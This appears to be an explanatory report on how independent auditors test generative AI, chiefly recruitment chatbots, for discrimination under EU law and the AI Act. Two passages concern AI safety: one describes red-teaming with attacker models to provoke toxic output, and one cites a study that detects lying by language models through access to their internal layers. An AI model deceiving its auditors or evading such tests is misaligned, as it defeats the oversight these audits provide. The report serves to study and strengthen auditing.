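# Independent audits of generative AI for bias and discrimination under the EU AI Act: who conducts them and what triggers them

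## What is an independent bias audit?

An independent bias audit examines whether an AI system disadvantages people because of their sex, ethnic origin, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The auditor works against stated criteria and has no stake in the system or the company behind it. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, is harder to audit because its output is open-ended and varies from one request to the next. The relevant European Union laws are the older anti-discrimination directives and the AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026.

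An employer that receives several hundred applications for a job might use a chatbot to summarise each one and rank the candidates. Three organisations may be involved in producing the shortlist. A developer trained the large language model that generates the text. The AI Act classes this as a general-purpose AI model because it can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A software company used the model to build a recruitment chatbot, adding its own instructions and a connection to the applicants' files, and sells the chatbot under its own name. Under the Act, the chatbot is the AI system and the software company is its provider. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

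INNOQ's *Definitions* reproduces the legal definition of an AI system, which includes machines that infer from their input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The definition covers the chatbot's summaries, which are content, and its ranking, which is a recommendation.

One company may provide both the model and the system. An employer that adapts a general chatbot for hiring can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, the class subject to the Act's strictest requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, then requires the original provider to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The difference between model and system matters to an auditor because testing the model alone leaves out the software company's instructions, the applicants'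 files and how the recruiter uses the ranking.

### When bias is unlawful

*Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (2025) defines bias in a generative model as systematic error or distortion that leads to favouritism towards certain groups, or to wrong assumptions drawn from learned patterns. It often appears as a difference in rates, for example if the chatbot shortlists 40 of every 100 applicants who grew up speaking German and 20 of every 100 who did not. Anyone with the data can calculate this statistical disparity, but the calculation alone is not enough to determine whether it breaks the law.

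The EU directives protect six grounds: gender, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) explains the two main prohibitions. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither requires intent, so an employer is liable for a discriminatory ranking even if nobody in the company knew of it.

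Now suppose the gap arises because the chatbot marks down applications with mistakes in German. If the job does not require flawless German, the practice is probably indirect discrimination. A law firm that needs people to draft official documents has a plausible justification, though a court would make the final decision. Using the same chatbot, with the same size of gap, could therefore be illegal for one employer and legal for another.

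If the chatbot ranked the same application lower under a Turkish name than under a German one, the quality of the applicant's German could not explain the difference, and the employer might face a claim of direct discrimination. The defence to such a claim in employment is narrow, because the characteristic must be a genuine and determining requirement of the job. Hacker and colleagues think most real examples of discrimination by older AI, which scores or classifies people, are legally indirect, although some could count as direct.

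Bias may also fall outside the law. Socio-economic status is not a protected ground under the directives, so a chatbot that marks down applicants from poor districts can be challenged only if this also disadvantages, say, an ethnic group. Some of the directives apply only to employment. In other areas, EU discrimination law mainly covers goods and services offered to the public, so a model that a law firm uses to draft individually negotiated contracts might not be covered. Conversely, an applicant whom an employer rejects because of her religion has a claim even if there is no statistical pattern.

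An auditor can therefore establish a disparity, and often its cause, but deciding whether it is legal requires facts about the job and the employer's reasons that testing the software cannot reveal. Under current non-discrimination law, the victim's claim is mainly against the deployer. Hacker and colleagues propose making the provider and deployer jointly liable, because the provider is often responsible for biased training data or badly chosen settings.

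### What can be wrong with the output

Rankings are easier to handle legally because decisions follow from them, whereas much generative output is only text or images. Hacker and colleagues sort the problem cases into discriminatory content, harassment, and remaining hard cases that existing law does not fit well.

Content can be discriminatory by leading to a disadvantageous decision, such as the rejection of a candidate or a credit application. Within limits, a statement alone can also be discriminatory. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that an employer discriminates directly by publicly announcing that he will not hire immigrants or gay people, even if he is not recruiting. From these judgments Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions: the statement must have an actual link to the employer's recruitment policy, it must have a decisive influence on hiring, at least in the eyes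 of the group concerned, and it must be public. A general-purpose chatbot that writes "gay people should not be hired" will usually not meet the first two conditions. But the same statement from an employer's recruitment chatbot is linked to hiring because recruitment is the chatbot's purpose.

Under the directives, harassment requires no decision, only unwanted conduct connected with a protected ground that has the purpose or effect of injuring someone's dignity and creating a hostile or humiliating environment. One example in the chapter is Luminous, a German language model that completed the words "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". A remark in a private chat is a borderline case, because a hostile environment usually takes more than one incident. In 2009 Germany's Federal Labour Court declined to find such an environment where xenophobic graffiti covered the walls of a workplace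 toilet, reasoning that the slurs affected only a small part of the premises. Hacker and colleagues answer that conversation is a chatbot's main function, and that a model that has produced an insult once will probably produce it for other users. They want courts to presume repetition unless the company proves that the output was an anomaly. Without that presumption, the claimant would probably have to collect outputs to similar queries, which amounts to commissioning a small audit.

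The hard cases are harmful stereotypes, misclassification and inadequate representation. A sentence such as "men are more boring than women" is a stereotype, but it doesn't deny anyone a job and is too mild to be harassment. The case for harassment is stronger with misclassification. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the service worked badly for them and insulted them, which Hacker and colleagues would treat as harassment. Inadequate representation is the hardest of the three to audit. In 2023 the *Washington Post* asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services and got only images of non-white people, although 63 per cent of food-stamp recipients in the United States were white. Each picture in such a set may be unobjectionable on its own, so an auditor has to count many outputs to find the skew and needs a benchmark to interpret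 the count. The benchmark could be equal representation of each group, its share of the population, its share of the people in that occupation, or a target that society has not yet reached. Hacker and colleagues list these options without choosing one.

Their analysis is exploratory, as they say, because courts have decided very few cases on discrimination by AI and even fewer on generative AI. *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025) finds that the AI Act's provisions on discrimination tend not to cover generative AI, while its provisions on generative AI tend not to cover discrimination. Discriminatory content that earlier law did not cover remains lawful. An audit of stereotypes or representation therefore has to take its criteria from elsewhere, such as a technical standard or the provider's own policy, and a bad result does not necessarily mean a breach of the law.

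### Who audits, and what is not an audit

The software company can audit its own chatbot. Its staff can read the instructions, training records and logs, and can fix a fault before the product goes on sale. But the company pays them and decides whether anyone else learns the result. The employer, as a customer, can also audit the chatbot before buying it, or later if the contract gives it that right. The employer has a motive to be thorough because it bears most of the liability. However, it sees only what the seller agrees to show, and if it finds a disparity in a tool it already uses, it has a reason not to disclose the finding.

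An independent audit, or third-party audit, is meant to remove both interests, but hiring an outsider is not enough to do so. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) places assessments on a scale of independence according to whether the developer or deployer controls the systems under examination, the questions and the disclosure of the findings. A credible assessor who is reasonably disinterested in the outcome is in the middle of the scale. At the top, nobody restricts the scope of the inquiry or how the assessor describes the results. A consultancy that lets the software company choose the test cases and veto publication is external but falls well short of the top.

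Independence can limit an auditor's access to data. To compare outcomes by ethnic origin, an auditor may need to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. Since July 2026, the European Union has allowed providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only providers of high-risk ones, to process such data where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate and no other party receives or accesses the sensitive data. Read literally, the second condition favours internal teams over outside auditors. The extension to deployers and to other systems also expressly creates no duty for them to look for bias.

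Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "impact assessment" interchangeably, and this confusion has practical consequences. Red-teaming, for instance, means attacking a system to provoke bad output, which can show that the system could insult an applicant but not how often it would. Three other activities are similar enough to an independent bias audit that they need to be distinguished from it.

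A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Besides bias, these requirements cover areas such as accuracy, documentation and cybersecurity. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, a procedure called internal control. In some cases, it is done instead by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Passing the assessment does not show that a particular employer's use of the system is free of discrimination.

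A public authority conducts an investigation using its legal powers. This is usually the national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. If the same company or group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally takes over. The AI Office may open an investigation on reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, order access to the system and impose fines, none of which an auditor can do. It may also appoint independent external auditors to assist it, in which case the audit is part of the investigation.

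A model evaluation measures what a model does on a set of tests, often before anyone has decided which products will use it. The results can be misleading evidence about discrimination. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* uses four case studies to show that when common bias tests don't match the aims of regulation, they can let through systems that look fair in the tests but discriminate in use. In the recruitment case, a model might give equally polite answers about every ethnic group but still rank some applicants lower when it is given real applications and the software company's instructions.

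### The AI Act and its timetable

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, outlines the Act's thirteen chapters by theme. Chapters II to IV classify AI systems by risk. The Act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for others, such as marking AI-generated content, and leaves the rest unregulated. Chapter V classifies general-purpose models by capability. The remaining chapters cover general and final provisions, support for innovation, supervision, and penalties.

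A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, or because it is a product regulated under existing safety law, or a safety component of one. The high-risk rules were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. The dates below follow Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026.

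| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, notified bodies, governance and penalties, but no fines yet for model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement starts, including against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
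| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The anti-discrimination directives apply to the employer whatever stage the AI Act has reached. The provider of the recruitment chatbot has more time, perhaps much more than the table suggests, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a chatbot that first went on sale in November 2027, and the provider could keep selling it, without a conformity assessment. Software companies often replace the language model inside a product with a newer one, so how long many hiring tools stay outside the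 rules will depend on whether regulators count that as a significant change.

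## How can an auditor show that a generative system discriminates?

To show that the recruitment chatbot discriminates, an auditor needs evidence that applicants from one group do worse than others and that the chatbot is the cause. The auditor first writes down which use to examine, which groups are at risk, which measure to apply and how large a gap is tolerable. The auditor then builds a set of test cases, runs them repeatedly, analyses the outputs and reports the findings. The measure is chosen before testing because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can often find one that makes the system look fair.

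### Choosing the use, the groups and the measure

The same chatbot may rank CVs for one employer and only summarise them for another, so the auditor has to specify which use is being tested. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Bias can enter at any stage. If the software fails to recognise foreign degrees during extraction, the shortlist will be skewed even if the scoring is even-handed. It makes sense to measure the gap between groups at the shortlist, where applicants gain or lose a chance of the job, and to test the earlier stages to find where it arises.

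The AI Act sets out which biases to look for, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 10(2)(f) will require them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must pay special attention where a system's outputs influence later inputs, as when a chatbot learns from its own past shortlists. Point (g) will also require them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not define bias, and neither point specifies how to measure it or how large a gap is tolerable.

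A harmonised standard, prEN 18283, is meant to supply the detail, but it is still a draft. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what it would require. Providers identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they choose and justify a measure and set their tolerance before testing. They record all of this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. The burden is on the provider to show that the system is acceptable. Providers must test the data and the output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.

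The Charter's list is longer than that of the anti-discrimination directives and includes language, social origin and property. A provider that follows the standard might therefore have to consider applicants from poor districts, whom the directives do not protect as such. But the standard also leaves the provider much freedom. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, summarises its scope as bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An auditor who checks the system only against its bias profile therefore learns only whether the company met its own target.

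Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, reach a similar conclusion about the Act's separate accuracy requirement. Choosing measures, weighing them against each other, selecting representative data and setting the threshold all involve judgements about which errors matter most. They expect the accuracy standard to prescribe a procedure and leave those judgements to the provider, so an independent auditor of bias should examine the choice of measure as well as the score.

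### Why the measures conflict

Napolitano imagines 100 job candidates in blue shoes and 100 in red, of whom 50 and 20 are qualified. Suppose a screening tool recommends 80 per cent of the qualified candidates in each group and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones. It then recommends 45 blue-shoe candidates (40 qualified, 5 unqualified) and 24 red-shoe candidates (16 and 8). Four common measures of fairness give different verdicts on this tool:

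| Measure | Blue shoes | Red shoes | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: share of all candidates recommended | 45% | 24% | No |
| Equal opportunity: share of qualified candidates recommended | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive equality: share of unqualified candidates recommended | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity: share of recommended candidates who are qualified | 89% | 67% | No |

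Better engineering cannot remove the conflict while the tool still makes mistakes. Let *b* be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its candidates who are qualified. If the tool recommends a share *t* of the qualified and *f* of the unqualified, the chance that a recommended candidate is qualified is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, this chance must differ too, unless *f* is zero and the tool never recommends an unqualified person. Under the same conditions, equal recommendation rates would require *t* = *f*, so recommendations would not depend on whether a candidate is qualified.

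A provider can exploit this by publishing whichever measure its product satisfies, which Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, calls "fairness hacking". Choosing the measure in advance makes that harder, although a provider that has already tested its product privately knows which one to choose. A claim of indirect discrimination begins with a disadvantage to a group, so the natural starting point is probably the share of all applicants in each group that the system recommends. Qualifications become relevant when the employer tries to justify the gap.

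### Building the test

A counterfactual test avoids much of this difficulty. The auditor changes only a sign of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and compares the outputs. If the auditor assigns the names at random, the two groups of CVs differ in qualifications only by chance, so any systematic gap in the outputs comes from the name.

The auditor can either submit every CV twice, once under a name from each group, or draw two sets of CVs from one pool and give each set names from a different group. Submitting the same CV twice is more sensitive, because each CV serves as its own control. Separate sets are better suited to a chatbot that ranks all applicants together, since it would otherwise compare a CV with its duplicate. In both cases the auditor should use many names for each group, because a single Turkish name might do badly for reasons specific to that name, and names also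 hint at age and social class.

Names signal sex and ethnic origin well, but they are less useful for other characteristics. To signal a disability, the auditor has to add something to the CV, perhaps membership of a patients' association, and the control CV needs a neutral membership in the same place. Age is even harder to test, because an older applicant normally has more experience.

Even a good counterfactual test detects only discrimination based on the feature it varies. If the chatbot marks applicants down for mistakes in German, the test shows no gap because both versions of the CV contain the same mistakes, but real applicants who grew up speaking another language would be at a disadvantage. The auditor needs data about real people to find such proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and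 Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch education agency whose system used age, type of education and distance, all of which can be proxies for ethnic origin. The paper suggests testing whether combinations of those features predict a person's ethnicity, which requires knowing the ethnicity of at least some of the people.

The same chatbot may shortlist an application in one run and reject it in the next, so the auditor should first submit some CVs several times unchanged. How often the decision changes shows how much variation occurs even when the name stays the same. Repeated runs don't replace additional CVs, because running 100 CVs ten times each produces 1,000 outputs but tests the chatbot on only 100 applications.

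### What the numbers show

An auditor could draw 2,000 CVs from one pool and randomly give 1,000 of them German names and the other 1,000 Turkish names. If the chatbot shortlists 300 of the CVs with German names and 240 of those with Turkish names, the selection rates are 30 per cent and 24 per cent. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, in this case 0.80.

American regulators apply a rule of thumb to this figure, the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. A ratio below 0.80 is generally a sign of adverse impact. The EU directives contain no such threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method for flagging individual decisions that may depend on a protected characteristic, and links it to the four-fifths rule and to the impact ratios that New York City requires employers to report.

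The chatbot just passes, since its ratio is exactly 0.80. It would fail with one fewer Turkish name on the shortlist. The ratio also depends on what the auditor counts. The chatbot rejects 70 per cent of one set and 76 per cent of the other, and the ratio of those rates is 0.92, which looks harmless. A more serious weakness is that the ratio does not reflect the number of CVs, so it cannot show whether the gap is due to chance.

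A significance test addresses that question. If the name made no difference, the best estimate of the shortlisting rate for both sets would be the combined rate, 540 out of 2,000, or 27 per cent. The gap between two random sets of 1,000 would then typically vary by a standard error of √(0.27 × 0.73 × 2/1,000), or about 2 percentage points. Dividing the actual gap of 6 points by the standard error gives a *z* of about 3.0. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *z* exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty.

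| | 1,000 CVs per set | 100 CVs per set |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 300 and 240 | 30 and 24 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.0 points | 6.3 points |
| *z* | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of so large a gap by chance | about 1 in 400 | about 1 in 3 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.51 to 1.27 |

With 100 CVs per set and the same rates, the difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the chatbot is fair. If the true rates were 30 and 24 per cent, a test of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in six. The auditor would need roughly 860 CVs per set for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap. A provider that wants a clean result can therefore get one by testing too few CVs.

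The draft standard could close that loophole by putting the burden of proof on the provider. If the bias profile set a minimum ratio of 0.90, the whole confidence interval should then lie above 0.90, and an interval from 0.51 to 1.27 would fail. Even a chatbot that shortlisted exactly 30 per cent of both sets would have to be tested on about 1,600 CVs per set to pass. It is uncertain whether the final standard will demand this much statistical rigour.

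In a very large test, by contrast, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 CVs per set, shortlisting rates of 30 and 29.5 per cent would differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.98. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and its confidence interval together with *z*. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Among twenty comparisons in which nothing is wrong, one will on average look significant. A regulator who screens many systems will get false alarms for the same reason.

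Submitting each CV under both names gives more information from the same number of applications. Suppose the chatbot shortlists 210 of 1,000 CVs under both names, 90 only under the German name and 30 only under the Turkish one. The totals are again 300 and 240. The test uses only the 120 CVs whose outcome changed, which should split about evenly if the name is irrelevant. A split of 90 to 30 gives a *z* of about 5.5, much stronger evidence than the 3.0 from separate sets.

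### Scoring free text

Shortlists are easy to count because each applicant is either on the list or not. If the chatbot only summarises CVs for a recruiter, there is no such yes-or-no result, and two summaries can differ in length, tone, emphasis and omissions. The auditor has to turn the text into numbers, using word counts, software that rates tone, human graders who do not see the applicants' names, or a second language model. Each method has its own errors. For example, a second model may give higher scores to a familiar style and fail to detect that a summary leaves out an applicant's strongest qualification.

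In the first of four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo and colleagues show how a standard score can miss discrimination. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs without names for a social worker's job, then made four versions of each, with stereotypically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarised the CVs. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in a new one. Another language model acted as the hiring manager and decided whom to interview.

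All five models' ROUGE scores were almost equal across groups, differing by at most 0.02. Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, so a company might have bought it on that basis. But when the simulated manager read Llama's summaries, it chose white candidates at a rate about 5 per cent higher than Black or Hispanic candidates, though the CVs were identical. The largest gap with Gemma-2-2B was under 2 per cent. When the researchers had Llama summarise the CVs without names and added the names only for the manager, the bias fell significantly, so most of it probably came from the summaries.

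Two summaries by the model Qwen-2 illustrate the failure. The one for "John Harris" was longer and warmer than the one for "Diego Hernandez", and it described John's interpersonal and communication skills as "excellent" but Diego's only as "strong". John got the interview, but Diego's summary had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33. When Zollo and colleagues compared tone, length and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability, Gemma ranked as the fairest model, which matched the interview decisions.

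The experiment shows that a summary can change a decision without containing anything offensive, and that a measure of text quality may not reveal this. Its numbers should not be applied to real hiring, because the manager was simulated and the models were small even for 2024, when the study appeared. A gap of 5 points between independent sets of 250 CVs could also easily be chance, although the matched CVs make the comparison more sensitive. A newer or larger model could favour a different group or none, so an auditor has to measure the actual product, ideally with human recruiters reading the summaries.

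### Passing a test and discriminating in use

The other three case studies concern offensive or degrading output, for which no shortlist exists. In the one on red-teaming, Zollo and colleagues used seven language models as attackers. They had each write 1,000 hostile question templates, inserted "women" as the target group and put the questions to four chatbots, then counted how often the answers exceeded a toxicity threshold. Llama3-8B was clearly the worst of the four with all seven attackers combined, but appeared to be the best when Mistral-7B was the only attacker.

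A company could choose the attacker for an adversarial test in good faith, or it could try several and publish the most favorable result. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not specify the attacker. An auditor can reduce this problem by using several attackers and publishing the result for each.

Another case study compared single questions with conversations. The researchers took 1,000 attacks from each of two attacking models, this time aimed at gay people, and placed them after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B on single questions, but more discriminatory in conversations. The effect also varied with the attacker and the subject, so no simple correction can turn single-question results into predictions about conversations.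 If recruiters discuss candidates with the chatbot at length, the test has to include long discussions.

The last case involves settings that users can change, such as the "guidance scale" in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Zollo and colleagues requested pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women at settings from 3 to 13 and used software to rate how sexualised each image was. At 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the images of Latina women scored much higher, while the other groups' scores hardly changed. A provider that tested only at 3 could truthfully report no disparity, and a customer could then unknowingly create one by raising the setting. The auditor of a recruitment chatbot should therefore test every setting that employers can adjust, including the instructions they give the model.

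A useful audit report therefore gives the product version, the date, the instructions and settings, the number of CVs and runs, and the result for every measure chosen in advance, including those the system passed. It also lists the uses and groups the auditor did not test. Publication matters because, as Napolitano points out, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepts.

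### What access lets an auditor establish

An auditor who can only send queries and read the answers can run every counterfactual test described above. These tests can establish a gap and, if names are assigned at random, show that the names cause it. They do not reveal which part of the product is responsible, whether the provider recently changed the model, or whether real recruiters follow the ranking. Activity logs help answer those questions because they record the actual applications, outputs and versions. They may show, for example, that recruiters interview only the top five candidates.

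Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, with different gaps between two groups. They then trained "probes", neural networks acting as auditors, to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. The probes varied in size and access. Some received only the classifier's prediction, some also received the raw score behind it, and some received data from the classifier's internal layers as well. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

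Access mattered most when the developer cheated. In a second experiment, with 1,500 classifiers, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the internal layers was decisive in catching this. In a third experiment, which aimed to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to one internal layer made the crucial difference, while extra data and computing power helped only modestly.

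The fairness result plausibly holds for chatbots too, because a gap in outcomes can be measured from the outputs, and more outputs give a better estimate. But the result comes from classifiers with five inputs, which are much simpler than a system that reads CVs. It also assumes that the provider answers honestly. An auditor who suspects that the provider is treating the audit's queries differently can ask for access to the model's internals or buy the product anonymously. Buying it is risky, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models may lose that access or face legal threats.

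Training data can help explain a gap. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven data sets, five tabular and two of medical images, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In some runs they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group. In others they strengthened the proxies or changed the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, as if past recruiters had rejected qualified people. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, and biased labels did more, especially in combination with proxies.

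An auditor with access to a hiring tool's training data should therefore check who made the earlier hiring decisions and how, as well as counting women and men. This applies most directly when the software company has trained the tool on such decisions. If the company uses a bought-in language model unchanged, the relevant data belong to the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues found that such companies may struggle to get the technical information they need to prove their own compliance. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. The information will go to the provider, so an outside auditor will benefit only if the provider passes it on.

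### Sensitive data and "other parties"

Tests with invented applicants don't require real people's data. Testing for proxies or checking the outcomes of actual applicants does require it, so Article 4a of the AI Act may apply. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced Article 10(5) with this provision, which covers special categories of data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit limited to them needs only an ordinary legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

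Article 4a sets six conditions. Other data must be inadequate, and condition (d) bars "other parties" from accessing the data. The organisation must restrict re-use and apply up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Only authorised persons bound by confidentiality may see the data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must record why the processing was necessary.

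The article does not mention auditors, and condition (d), read literally, excludes them. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations (2024)* reads the identical condition in the old Article 10(5) just as strictly. It gives the example of a European team that wants to build an unbiased recruitment system and shares sensitive data with overseas researchers who specialise in bias. The GDPR has mechanisms for such sharing, but the AI Act's condition would make it unlawful.

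A narrower reading relies on those mechanisms. In the GDPR, a "processor" handles data for an organisation under its instructions and is not a third party. If "other parties" means "third parties", a provider could engage the auditor as a processor, perhaps on its own premises, and count the auditor's staff among its authorised persons. The drafting history slightly supports this reading. A presentation published by the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), shows that the Commission's original proposal required only "appropriate" safeguards and describes the European Parliament's May 2023 addition as a ban on transmission to a "third party". However, the final text says "other parties" and prohibits access as well as transmission.

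Even if the narrower reading is correct, it weakens the audit, because a processor must follow the provider's instructions on how to use the data, whereas an independent auditor should decide what to examine. Also, once the provider has corrected the bias and deleted the data, as the deletion rule requires, nobody can repeat the original analysis.

In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the proposed article in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They asked for the standard of strict necessity, which the final text adopted, and insisted that the GDPR continues to apply in full and that data protection authorities should supervise the processing. They did not discuss outside auditors, but they announced joint guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which would be a suitable place to clarify the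 matter.

Meanwhile, an auditor can work around condition (d) in several ways. One is to have the provider's staff run the auditor's code on the sensitive data and share only the totals for each group, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals. The auditor then has to trust that the staff used the right data, and can only partly check this, for instance by comparing the totals with other records.

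The auditor can also ask applicants directly for their ethnic origin, with their explicit consent, and receive only application numbers and outcomes from the employer. The employer then never holds the sensitive data and does not need Article 4a. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes such trusted third parties and their drawbacks. Accurate estimates need high response rates, the company cannot check the demographic data, and every additional organisation that holds data increases the security risk. Applicants who have just been rejected may also be unwilling to answer.

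If nobody can link outcomes to individuals' characteristics, public statistics may still help. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes combining a company's records with a census. A bank may know its customers' occupations but not their ethnicity. The census contains both, so an auditor can use occupation to estimate how a lending model treats each ethnic group. The same method could work for recruitment if both sources include occupation and education. The less closely those variables are related to ethnicity, the wider the range of possible gaps between groups, and that range may be consistent with both a fair system and a discriminatory one.

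## Does high-risk classification bring in an outside auditor?

High-risk classification usually does not bring in an outside auditor. Once the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, the provider of a new recruitment chatbot will have to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on bias, but will carry out the assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and for products such as medical devices whose own safety laws already require one.

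### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the Act. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product regulated by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Article 6(2) covers a system whose intended use appears in Annex III.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It gives an exhaustive list of particular uses within each area. Point 4, on employment, includes recruitment and selection. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday entitlement is also used for personnel work, but it is not high-risk because that use is not listed.

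The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission reads these rules. Article 6(5) required them by 2 February. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy's guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

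Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so a CV-ranking tool is high-risk before any employer has used it. Promising that a recruiter will always make the final decision does not change the classification, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems.

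### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise cover, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. One of four conditions must apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
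- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. An example is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly. Scoring, ranking, and labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" all go beyond a narrow procedural task. A system that recommends an outcome or evaluates a particular case does more than prepare the decision. Dividing a product into modules does not help it meet the conditions if the modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, because the draft treats them as one system. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together.

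A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Ranking job applicants is clearly profiling, so the recruitment chatbot cannot use the exemption.

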